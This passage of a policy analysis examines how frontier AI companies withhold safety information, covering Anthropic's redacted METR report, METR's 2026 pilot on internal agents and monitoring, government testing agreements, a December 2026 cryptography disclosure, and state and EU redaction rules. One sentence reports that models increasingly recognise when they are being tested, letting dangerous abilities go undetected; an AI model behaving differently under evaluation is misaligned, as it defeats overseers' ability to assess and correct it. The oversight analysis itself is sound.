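Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the November redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. The company's head for the UK and Ireland gave the same two reasons to a House of Commons committee on 4 December (White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). Which reason applies matters because, on one reading of commitment VII, a company has to weigh only its commercial secrets against the public benefit.

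Calling this a risk ground is more defensible than it may sound. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for AI companies to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. If he is right that capabilities are advancing too fast, publishing a method for advancing them faster would increase risk in the ordinary sense, even if Anthropic lost no money. The harm could not be undone, because competitors would still know the method.

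This argument is strongest for information that rivals could use to copy Anthropic's methods, such as which parts of research it hands over to AI and how it checks the results. It is weaker for measurements of how much faster research has become, although those can show rivals where to invest. Anthropic did let METR publish the finding that the company's progress had doubled, mostly because of AI. That finding may encourage competitors to copy the approach, so Anthropic evidently thinks informing the public is worth the risk of some acceleration.

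The risk ground has no obvious limit. Almost any technical detail about a leading model would help somebody build a better one. If that counts as a risk, the commercial ground becomes redundant, because a company could redact any trade secret on the risk ground instead. The argument also assumes that faster rivals make the world less safe, which depends on who they are, and it is awkward for a company that is itself accelerating. Nor does it fit Anthropic's own wording. The risk ground in the Opus 4.6 report covered information that would "directly increase misuse-related risk", and faster research by a competitor is not misuse.

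The commercial reading doesn't depend on those assumptions. A way to double the speed of research is among the most valuable secrets an AI company can have, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. On this reading, Anthropic must show that disclosure would harm its business out of proportion to the benefit to society. That benefit is unusually large here, because the evidence bears on whether AI development has begun to speed itself up, and White agrees that METR's findings are serious. Anthropic might still be able to justify withholding recipes, which would help competitors a great deal but reveal little to the public about the size of the risk. Withholding even a summary of the bottleneck analysis would be harder to justify.

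The same fact can do both kinds of harm, so it seems most sensible to treat acceleration as both a risk and a commercial matter, and to weigh it against the public benefit either way. Otherwise a company could avoid this test by choosing the other label. Anthropic may well have weighed some of this. White accepts that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and calls this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. But the letter doesn't cover what Anthropic weighed or when it might publish more. A date would be useful, because secrets about research methods probably lose their value quickly in such a fast-moving field.

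White's letter does not mention Seoul, although Britain co-hosted the summit and the committee was asking about the kind of information that commitment VII covers. Anthropic could have cited the exception and pointed out that it had already shared the details with METR, which fits the undefined term "trusted actor" as well as anyone does. But citing the commitments would have reminded the committee that companies should share with trusted actors what they can't publish, and a parliamentary committee might claim to be a trusted actor.

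Both grounds are weaker against a confidential request than against publication. A committee of MPs doesn't train AI models, so showing it the evidence wouldn't speed up anyone's AI development unless the evidence leaked. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, made a similar point in his reply the same day, also headed *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that Anthropic could still disclose it to the committee in confidence. He added that the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI developers were putting competition ahead of public safety. That is a fair response to the commercial ground but less fair to the risk ground, since Anthropic could reply that it is trying not to speed up a race between developers. Byrne asked for the unredacted report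 by 11 December.

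## METR's 2026 risk report on four companies

Besides reviewing Anthropic's reports, METR ran a pilot in February and March 2026 with four signatories at once: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The pilot examined the risk from AI agents that these companies use in-house, which outsiders otherwise have almost no way of examining. The companies gave METR more access than any signatory had promised an evaluator in Seoul, but kept considerable control over what the public would read.

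### The terms of the pilot

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the arrangement. Each company first gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the unedited reasoning a model writes before it answers). Each company also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI inside the company, and how fast progress was going.

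METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public facts METR could publish. Before approving any, a company could withdraw for any reason without the public finding out. A company that stayed could redact any non-public information about itself or have METR publish it without naming the company.

METR wrote the public report last. It sent the companies a draft a week before the planned publication date to notify them, not to seek their approval, and made minor edits in response to their comments.

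METR noted a redaction only when it considered the removed material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it admits was subjective. Readers therefore can't count the redactions or tell which company made each one. The report opens by stating that, apart from the redactions it notes, the companies removed nothing important to those conclusions. METR says the report doesn't note the removal of some interesting details that supported its main claims.

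This rule works fairly well for readers who have the same question as METR. It does little for someone who wants to know, for example, whether Meta is following its own safety framework, because redacted text could answer that question without changing METR's conclusions. Anthropic marked its redactions, so readers could at least see where information was missing and ask about it.

The terms were also looser than the exception in commitment VII, because a company could redact anything that wasn't already public without having to argue that publication would increase risk or give away a commercial secret. Some of the redactions would presumably have met the Seoul test, but outsiders can't say how many. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept that there are legitimate reasons to leave some details out of public reports on outside assessments, but they think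 these reasons fall far short of explaining the existing gaps. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but several of the co-authors are METR staff who have seen more of the withheld material than almost anyone outside the companies.

### Why METR prefers these terms to the old ones

METR calls the pilot's terms a meaningful improvement because no company had the right to approve the public report, but it says it did not design the pilot to provide "robust accountability".

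Under earlier agreements, companies did have the right to review and approve certain METR evaluation reports. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve what METR published. The same kind of review applied to METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, later listed what had been removed from the GPT-5 report: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. He said the removals did not affect METR's conclusions or tone.

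OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, but it seems to have used this power sparingly. METR (2026) explained in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company would check only for confidential material. METR published that evaluation in June 2026, about five weeks after the pilot report, so the better terms had not replaced the old ones.

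Companies in the pilot could hide evidence but could not veto METR's conclusions, even if METR had found something badly wrong across the industry. Their right to withdraw without public notice partly weakened this safeguard. A company that disliked its private report could leave before approving anything, and METR could then no longer use its evidence. Readers can't tell whether a company missing from the public report declined to take part, was never invited, or left partway through. The company with the most worrying private report has the strongest reason to leave, so any resulting bias probably makes the industry look safer than it is.

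METR says it offered silent withdrawal partly because its work relies on good relations with the companies. Some of them might not have joined without that option, and the pilot would then have been smaller or not happened at all.

### What readers learn about the industry but not about a company

METR's overall assessment covers the four companies' internal agents as a group. A legislator can learn from it whether a danger exists at the leading companies and roughly how serious an informed outsider thinks it is. The report also attributes some information to named companies, such as findings from a separate exercise in which a METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring, according to METR's *Updates*. But each company decided which of its non-public facts could appear, and METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety.

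Suppose, as an invented example, that such a report said one of four companies left some of its internal agents unmonitored, without naming it. Legislators would know about the problem and could write a rule for everyone, but customers could not avoid the company and journalists would not know whom to ask. Each company could let people assume the problem was at one of the others, and the three that did monitor their agents would get no credit.

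METR (2026) explains that, to protect confidential information, its staff may not use the non-public information they hold when they comment on AI developers. They may point out that a company's published framework lacks a certain component, but outside official publications they should avoid sweeping verdicts on how one company compares with the rest.

There is a decent argument for not comparing companies in a first assessment, because the company that shares the most evidence also exposes the most faults. A ranking could punish it for being open and lead all four to share less next time. This argument is weaker if the assessments become routine. METR was much blunter when it reviewed a single company. It wrote in May that Anthropic's evidence on automated research was inadequate, and Anthropic continued to give METR access. METR wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what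 companies disclose to the assessor and to the public.

The pilot helped with commitment VIII, under which companies must explain how outsiders take part in assessing risk. The public knows who the evaluator was, what kinds of access it had and the limits of its independence. A year earlier, Google had disclosed much less about the outside testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Checking a company against its own framework

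Even an unredacted version of METR's report would not have shown whether each company keeps its own promises. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, published by Aidan Homewood and colleagues in May 2025, proposes having an outside reviewer check this by comparing a company's actions with the commitments in its safety framework. Anthropic and G42 had already committed to commissioning such reviews by then.

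The reviewer would first turn broad promises into checkable points. Homewood and colleagues give the example of keeping a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe, accurate after release. They break this aim into five yes-or-no questions, such as whether two named employees monitor the safety case and whether staff review the threats every quarter. The reviewer would then test a random selection of these points and note any failures.

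This kind of review doesn't judge the framework's quality, so a company with a vague one could pass easily. Homewood and colleagues recognise that a review of vague commitments could become a box-ticking exercise, and one remedy they suggest is for reviewers to identify the commitments that need a clearer definition. Publishing that list would be useful in itself, and it seems unlikely to expose any secrets because the framework is already public.

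They rate six kinds of firm as possible reviewers. Specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research score high on knowledge of AI but low on experience of compliance reviews. The Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) score low on knowledge of AI but high on experience of compliance reviews, and also do well on handling sensitive information. The more thorough versions of the proposal therefore combine both kinds of firm.

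| Version | Reviewer | Evidence | What the public gets | What others get in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimalist | A Big Four firm | Documents on how the company governs itself, such as organisation charts and board minutes | Confirmation that a review took place | Nothing |
| More ambitious | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluator | Also internal procedures and staff interviews | The overall result | A summary report |
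| Comprehensive | A Big Four firm and several specialists | Also daily operations and technical systems | A summary report | More detailed results |

The recipients in the last column are large customers, industry bodies and government. The comprehensive version is close to what commitment VII describes, with a general account for the public and the details for trusted actors. Under the minimalist version, the public would learn almost nothing, since the company could keep even the result private. Homewood and colleagues point to a precedent in nuclear energy, where the World Association of Nuclear Operators keeps its reviews confidential but a plant can announce that it has had one. However, government inspectors also oversee nuclear plants.

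The proposal by Homewood and colleagues is most useful on secrecy. It lists 24 sources of evidence that a reviewer might use and rates how confidential each one is. Only eight are rated highly confidential, and six of those are technical, such as system logs and model weights. A company could therefore allow a fairly thorough review, with staff interviews and process documents, without revealing its most valuable secrets. A company that refuses every kind of review can't plausibly blame trade secrets alone. However, interviews and documents are weaker evidence than logs of what a system did.

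### Cost, leaks and dependence on access

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a limited outside audit lasting from several weeks to a few months would cost $300,000 to $600,000. A deeper audit would cost $1 million or more, and continuous monitoring could cost several million dollars a year. Google or Meta could easily pay any of these sums, and METR's unpaid assessments mainly take up employees' time. Smaller signatories have a stronger objection because, as Homewood and colleagues note, some expenses, such as management time and legal work, stay the same however modest the review is.

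Leaks are a more serious worry, because every outsider who sees a secret could leak it. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents through third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. METR itself had two incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed its publicly accessible infrastructure. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

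METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, refers to each unreleased model by an animal codename, and lets only the researchers working on a model see its output. It also logs slips and near misses. Companies can add their own protections. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, as some advisers do before a corporate merger. They also describe software that protects both sides' secrets during a test. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems.

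The danger of leaks is a reason to limit who sees the evidence, but it doesn't justify hiding from the public that evidence is missing. Marking a redaction can occasionally reveal information, particularly when readers have only four companies to guess from, and METR warns staff in its rules that even confirming they lack access to something does so. But METR could have published the total number of redactions without that problem.

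The hardest objection to answer is that evaluators depend on the companies. METR's dependence is not mainly financial, since it reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. It also now refuses donations from anyone employed at a frontier company, though Elizabeth Barnes of METR had previously written that it was open to donations from individual AI company employees, within limits.

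However, only developers, not donors, can give METR access to unreleased models and internal company logs. Brundage and colleagues observe that evaluators generally depend on companies' goodwill for such access, under confidential contracts that differ from case to case. METR acknowledges that, as a result, it set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions in the pilot and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. One reader commented under METR's summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

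That comment is probably right about the balance of power, but it makes the omissions sound worse than they were. A careful evaluator should drop a claim it can't defend and doesn't need. The redactions are more troubling, because METR might have avoided some of those it chose not to contest, and readers can't judge which.

Some proposals would change who pays for assessments. An article in Tech Policy Press calls for frontier companies to pay into a common fund, starting with the Frontier Model Forum's founding members. This would help evaluators that now rely on fees from the companies they examine, but METR takes no such fees and still has the problem with access. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) supports third-party assessments "where appropriate", but its members decide when that is, so its position would not change access.

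Brundage and colleagues propose that if a company refuses an auditor access without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do when a client withholds records. A company could still protect a real secret by giving a good reason, and independent mediators would help settle disputes. In METR's pilot, by contrast, a company could withdraw without giving a reason, and the public would never know it had taken part.

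## What governments are told in private

When a company withholds details from the public under commitment VII, it should still share them with trusted actors, including its home government. If companies do this, the exception is much easier to defend, because government testers can safely study instructions for making a weapon that nobody should publish. Unlike METR, a government can also regulate if it dislikes what it finds. On this view, the public doesn't need to read every detail as long as someone competent outside the company has.

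The argument works only if companies inform governments early enough for them to act, and governments do act. Some newer laws require companies to report to the authorities, but the British and US governments depend on voluntary agreements to test unreleased models.

### Agreements with government testers

Eleven of the twenty signatories are American, so the US arrangements matter most. The US testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The announced agreements cover five of the eleven American signatories.

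NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026) summarises the terms of the agreements. CAISI can test models before and after release. Companies frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards so that testers can measure what a model can do, not just how often it refuses. Staff from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. This is more than any signatory promised in Seoul. But the announcement doesn't cover what CAISI may publish about a company's model.

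CAISI has stopped publishing its research. According to a Wall Street Journal story summarised by Gizmodo, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told it to stop issuing reports, though it was expected to keep evaluating models internally. By November 2026 it had no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

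The White House has set up a second channel through an executive order that asks companies to show the government powerful new models before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says the job of setting up the classified tests falls jointly to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which has lost a third of its staff.

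Officials finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration has since declined to give key documents about it to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued under the Freedom of Information Act. This differs from the commercial-sensitivity exception, which lets companies withhold details about their models, because the government is withholding its own rules for receiving those details.

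Britain's AI Security Institute focuses on testing the most advanced models before deployment. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through this testing, but note that it has no legal power to demand a model and relies on the companies' goodwill.

Events in autumn 2026 showed that the institute also depends on the US government. On 25 September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had asked developers not to share new models with the institute before release, but had now dropped the request (*US reverses course on Britain's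 testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). The refusals may therefore have resulted more from the US government's request than from the companies' own reluctance.

The public can more easily find out what Britain's AI Security Institute publishes than what its agreements allow it to publish. The institute has announced a research memorandum with Google DeepMind, and it publishes comparative studies. In one, it found that recent open models match the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The public can learn a good deal about the field from such studies, but they don't replace test results for a company's newest model.

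South Korea's AI safety institute signed a memorandum in June 2026 with OpenAI, an American signatory to the Seoul commitments. *S. Korea 4th country to forge AI security alliance with OpenAI* (IANS, 2026) reports that the two will prepare a global framework for evaluating AI security and exchange technical information to develop safety assessments suited to the Korean language and society. They had not yet settled the details, and the science ministry's announcement, as IANS reported it, mentioned neither early access to models nor publication of results. The two South Korean signatories, Naver and Samsung, are not parties to this agreement.

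| | United States | Britain | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | Google DeepMind and OpenAI have agreements; Anthropic has also submitted models | OpenAI |
| What they share | Models, often with reduced safeguards | Models for testing | Technical information for safety assessments |
| Before release? | Yes, and also afterwards | Often, but at the companies' discretion | Not mentioned |
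| What is public about the terms | A summary | The existence of agreements, with some details | A summary, with details still to be settled |
| What the institute publishes | Nothing new, after officials told it to stop | Comparative research | Not mentioned |

### How often governments see a model before release

NIST wrote in May 2026 that CAISI had completed "more than 40 such evaluations", some on unreleased advanced models. The total also includes assessments done after release, and NIST gave neither a breakdown nor the number of models companies had released in the same period, so the figure can't show how many reached the public untested. Cavanaugh and Camilleri's figure for Britain counts the flaws testers found, not the models companies submitted.

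The known failures to give governments early access are individual cases. Google gave the British institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its public release, and Anthropic twice declined to submit models around September 2026. Governments clearly see some models early, but a reader can't assume they saw any particular one early.

Early access to a model is also less useful than it used to be. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now more often recognise when they are being tested, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. Government testers therefore need information about how the company trained and used the model, as well as the model itself. Questioning Claude Opus 4.6, for example, could hardly have shown METR how much Anthropic had changed its training. Commitment VII covers this kind of information by calling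 for companies to share "more detailed information", but the published summaries of the agreements focus much more on testing than on company records.

### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had independently discovered mathematical flaws in some of the encryption that internet traffic relies on. The flaws don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. Both companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

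Part of this was already public by then. On 2 December the White House cyber office, the NSA and CISA said in their *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* (2026) that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. They named neither the companies nor the algorithms. The NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. According to Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026), its guidance also listed encryption methods to find and remove, some of them widely used to secure websites.

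Britain learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid. He declined to name the algorithms, and said that questions about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret were "for NSA" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

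This is an example of graded disclosure, in which each audience gets only as much detail as someone judges it can safely have.

| Audience | What it received |
|---|---|
| US government | Reports from both companies before the public knew, and a say in what to disclose |
| Britain's cyber agency | A classified briefing from its US partner |
| Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company | A briefing, according to its chief executive |
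| Operators of sensitive US networks | Public guidance to move faster and remove certain methods |
| General public | The existence of the weaknesses, an assurance that there is no immediate threat, and advice to upgrade |

The companies' statement did not mention the Seoul commitments, so the episode is not evidence that the companies were following them. It does show how a company could apply the risk ground of the exception without staying silent.

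The case for withholding the methods is very strong. A software company can often fix a bug with an update, but the only remedy for a flaw in the mathematics is to replace the algorithm wherever people use it. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish replacing it in their systems in the first half of 2027, and Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems is the end of 2030. Publishing the attack now could give criminals and hostile states years to use it.

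Even announcing that the weaknesses exist carries some risk, because rival researchers then know that a search will succeed. If commitment VII is read as allowing secrecy whenever disclosure would increase risk, a company could have said nothing. The companies and the government evidently thought the warning was worth the risk, because organisations need a reason to bring forward an expensive upgrade. This is an example of the weighing test being applied to risk as well as to commercial secrets.

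It is harder to decide whether they should have named the algorithms. Naming them would show attackers where to look, and the advice to defenders is to move to the post-quantum standards whichever algorithm is weak. But a large organisation can't replace everything at once, and would like to know where to start.

The secret also began to leak. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the clues that had appeared by 4 December. Cloudflare's chief executive advised people to assume that the weaknesses affected RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two main methods that protect today's web. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely respected cryptographic library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the discovery might be an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. A source told the security expert Bruce Schneier that one such curve, P-256, was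 broken in the cryptographers' sense. If these clues are right, withholding the names now protects less than it did, but otherwise some organisations may be replacing the wrong things first.

Partial disclosure also did other harm. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that cryptocurrencies plunged and cybersecurity shares soared while investors tried to interpret the warnings. Two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic had published research on a theoretical attack on the post-quantum standards, and many people confused the two. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in those standards, but Soghoian points out that it named no algorithms and did not seem to address the private discoveries. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked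 modern encryption but still wanted businesses to upgrade quickly.

Some of this confusion was avoidable. In their statement on Saturday 5 December, the companies explained that the weaknesses were mathematical, did not affect the post-quantum standards and were unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers. Publishing those facts on Wednesday seems unlikely to have been any more dangerous. Soghoian worries that panic will lead to a rushed upgrade, without the years of planning and testing that preceded the year 2000, and that it could take important systems offline.

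The companies are also withholding their "exact discovery timelines", and their case for this is weaker. An attacker might learn something from how long the search took, but a date alone would be of little use. Readers need the dates to judge whether the companies reported promptly and how long the government waited before warning anyone. The companies say only that they made the discoveries "in recent months", and give no separate reason for keeping the dates secret.

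It was also an unusually easy disclosure for the companies, because the flaw was in other people's cryptography and finding it showed how capable their models are. A company that discovers a serious flaw in its own safeguards has much more reason to keep quiet, even with a government.

### Whether private sharing can replace publication

Hazardous details are probably better shared privately than published. The public could do little with the mathematics of the attack, while the NSA and its British counterpart can check it and tell operators what to replace. But customers, voters and legislators use public information to decide whether to trust or regulate a company, and they can't base those decisions on a document that only officials have read.

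Outsiders usually can't tell whether officials have received a private briefing. If a company briefs its government in secret, its public documents may look the same as those of a company that told nobody. The public learned about the cryptography briefings only because the government and then the companies chose to reveal them.

This problem is fairly easy to solve, because an institute can confirm that it received something without revealing the contents. Whitehouse similarly vouched for a discovery he wouldn't describe. A company could add one line to each model card naming the government bodies that tested the model and the dates they received it. The existence of an unreleased model may be secret, but the company can disclose these details once the model is on sale. CAISI could give American companies the kind of statement that McCaslin and colleagues accept in place of hazardous details,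 but this seems less likely because CAISI has been silent since officials told it to stop publishing.

Confidential sharing can also remove experts from public debate. Soghoian understands that the people who know the details of the cryptographic weaknesses have promised secrecy and would risk losing access to further information if they spoke. Some secrecy of this kind is unavoidable, but it may prevent the people best placed to correct a false rumour from doing so.

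Some signatories may have no suitable government body to report to. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count organisations like the British institute in ten other countries, including France, where Mistral is based. It is less clear whether the two signatories from the United Arab Emirates have such a body. A ministry without technical staff can receive a report but can't do much to check it. One of the two, the Technology Innovation Institute, would also be reporting to its owner, because it is part of the Abu Dhabi government.

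A company in that position could turn to a foreign institute, since the Seoul text lists home governments as only one kind of trusted actor. OpenAI has agreements with institutes in Britain, Japan and South Korea as well as the United States. But a foreign institute has limited staff and may prefer to focus on the leading models. The company's own government may also object, as the US government did when it asked developers not to share models with Britain.

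A government may also want its companies to succeed. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said after the cryptography announcement that cooperation between the companies and the government was essential to national security and "America's commercial leadership". NIST's stated aims for the testing agreements include understanding the state of international AI competition. US senator Budd (2026), arguing for the value of CAISI's research in *CAISI Letter*, also says the research deepens America's competitive ecosystem.

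The administration's influence over CAISI is another reason to doubt the body's independence. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials recently asked staff at CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to report informally to a White House office. Congress has not written CAISI's duties into law, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out, so the administration can change them fairly easily.

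An intelligence agency has a different conflict of interest, because it may want to exploit a weakness it should be helping to fix. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about the cryptographic flaws, though he offers no evidence that it did and says that only people with classified access could answer. The US government has a process for deciding whether to reveal security flaws it finds, but he thinks the process favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography.

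A reasonable reply to these suspicions is that a government that wants its AI industry to prosper also wants to avoid a disaster, and that companies may be more candid with officials who are on good terms with them. A government that only wanted to protect its industry would not have issued the US agencies' December warning, which unsettled markets and will cost American businesses a lot of money.

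Foreign institutes can also provide a more impartial check. Britain is home to none of the signatories, so it has less reason than the United States to overlook their faults. But it can't compel them to share anything. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow louder. If the institute criticises a company too harshly, it may not get access to that company's next model.

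## How later laws and the White House accord treat withheld information

California, New York and the European Union have each adopted rules on what an AI company may leave out of its published safety documents. In September 2026, six companies also signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The two state laws require a company to disclose and explain any redaction, which fixes what was probably the worst flaw in the Seoul exception. The EU's code does not fix that flaw, but it gives a public authority the full report. The accord neither fixes the flaw nor gives a public authority the full report. None of the four texts requires a company to weigh its secrets against the benefit to society, as commitment VII does.

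### California's SB 53

California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Its most extensive requirements apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) requires these companies to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved.

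A company may make redactions that are "necessary to protect" its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. In the published version it must describe the character of the redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

SB 53's exception for trade secrets is narrower than Seoul's exception for "sensitive commercial information". Trade secret law generally protects only information that is valuable because competitors don't know it, and that its owner has tried to keep secret. SB 53 doesn't define "trade secret", so a court would presumably apply the ordinary meaning, and a test result that would merely frighten customers is hard to classify as one. The word "necessary" in SB 53 also limits how much a company can cut, much as "except insofar as" does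 in the Seoul text.

In another respect, SB 53 is more lenient than the Seoul commitments. Suppose a company finds a cheap training method that also makes its models harder to control. SB 53 would let the company redact the method as a trade secret, however useful it would be to outside researchers, but the company would still have to summarise the danger. Under commitment VII, it would also have to weigh the benefit to society of publishing the method, and might sometimes have to publish it.

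Under SB 53, no state authority automatically receives the redacted passages or has a right to inspect them on request. Developers must keep the passages for five years, but this helps only if somebody can later demand to see them. The attorney general, who alone can sue over a breach, would presumably seek the full text during a lawsuit. An unexplained redaction would probably make a document non-compliant. A large developer that publishes a non-compliant document faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is a small sum for a company like Google.

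Employees may be a better check than officials. SB 53 bars companies from using contracts or policies to stop the staff who manage these risks from telling the attorney general about a violation they have reasonable cause to believe occurred. A safety researcher who knows that a company has falsely labeled a bad result a trade secret could therefore report it.

SB 53 also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the models they use in-house, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Only staff with a specific need to know may read these summaries, and the public can't obtain them through a records request. The exemption from records requests is less selective than the Seoul exception because it covers each summary as a whole, including any harmless parts. Legislators justified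 it by finding that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident, and did not mention trade secrets in that finding.

More seriously, the redaction rule does not cover what a company leaves out of a summary, and most of what a company must publish about its tests is summary. A company that never includes a test score in its report has redacted nothing, so it has nothing to mark. An analysis for the California Assembly observed that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures" and simply requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

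SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. This ban would probably cover a company that summarised an alarming result as reassuring, but is less likely to cover one that described the result vaguely.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York copied California's redaction rule almost word for word into its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* contains the same grounds for withholding information, the same duty to describe and justify a redaction, and the same requirement to keep the full text for five years. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no company has yet had to follow it.

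The version that legislators passed in 2025 was much tougher. It let the attorney general see a company's unredacted safety protocol on request, according to *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), a summary by the law firm Hunton. Penalties ran up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat violations, according to a comparison with SB 53 by the technology industry group CCIA.

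In 2026 the New York Legislature repealed that text and replaced it with one modelled on California's. The new text dropped the attorney general's right to read the unredacted version and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Losing the right of access seems the bigger concession. Fines deter companies from giving false reasons for redactions only if someone can detect them, and the state seldom will if it can't read the redacted text.

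New York kept a few advantages over California. A new office in its Department of Financial Services will receive the confidential summaries about in-house models and may pass them to other government bodies. California's law provides for sharing only incident reports and reports from employees. California officials must also "strongly consider" trade secrets and security before they share anything, whereas New York officials may choose whether to consider them. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests using an existing platform for financial regulators to share the reports securely with other states. The public would still not see the reports, because New York, like California, exempts them from its freedom of information law.

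The office can also write regulations, and may consider requiring companies to publish more. It could close the gap around summaries by, for example, requiring a standard table of test results in which a missing score would be obvious.

On 17 November Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI unit to enforce the Act, and the new office has opened registration for large developers, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that a proposed second version of the law would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors. These audits might restore some of the scrutiny that the 2026 amendments removed, depending on what the auditors could see.

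### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission says the Code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets much looser rules for what such a company tells the public than for what it tells the regulator.

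The regulator is the AI Office, part of the European Commission. A company that follows the Code gives the office its full safety framework, and a report on each model's risks by the time the model goes on the market. The company may redact the office's copy of the model report only if national security law requires it to. It must also keep detailed descriptions of its tests and their results, and provide them if the office asks. It cannot refuse in order to protect trade secrets, because the AI Act requires officials to keep those confidential.

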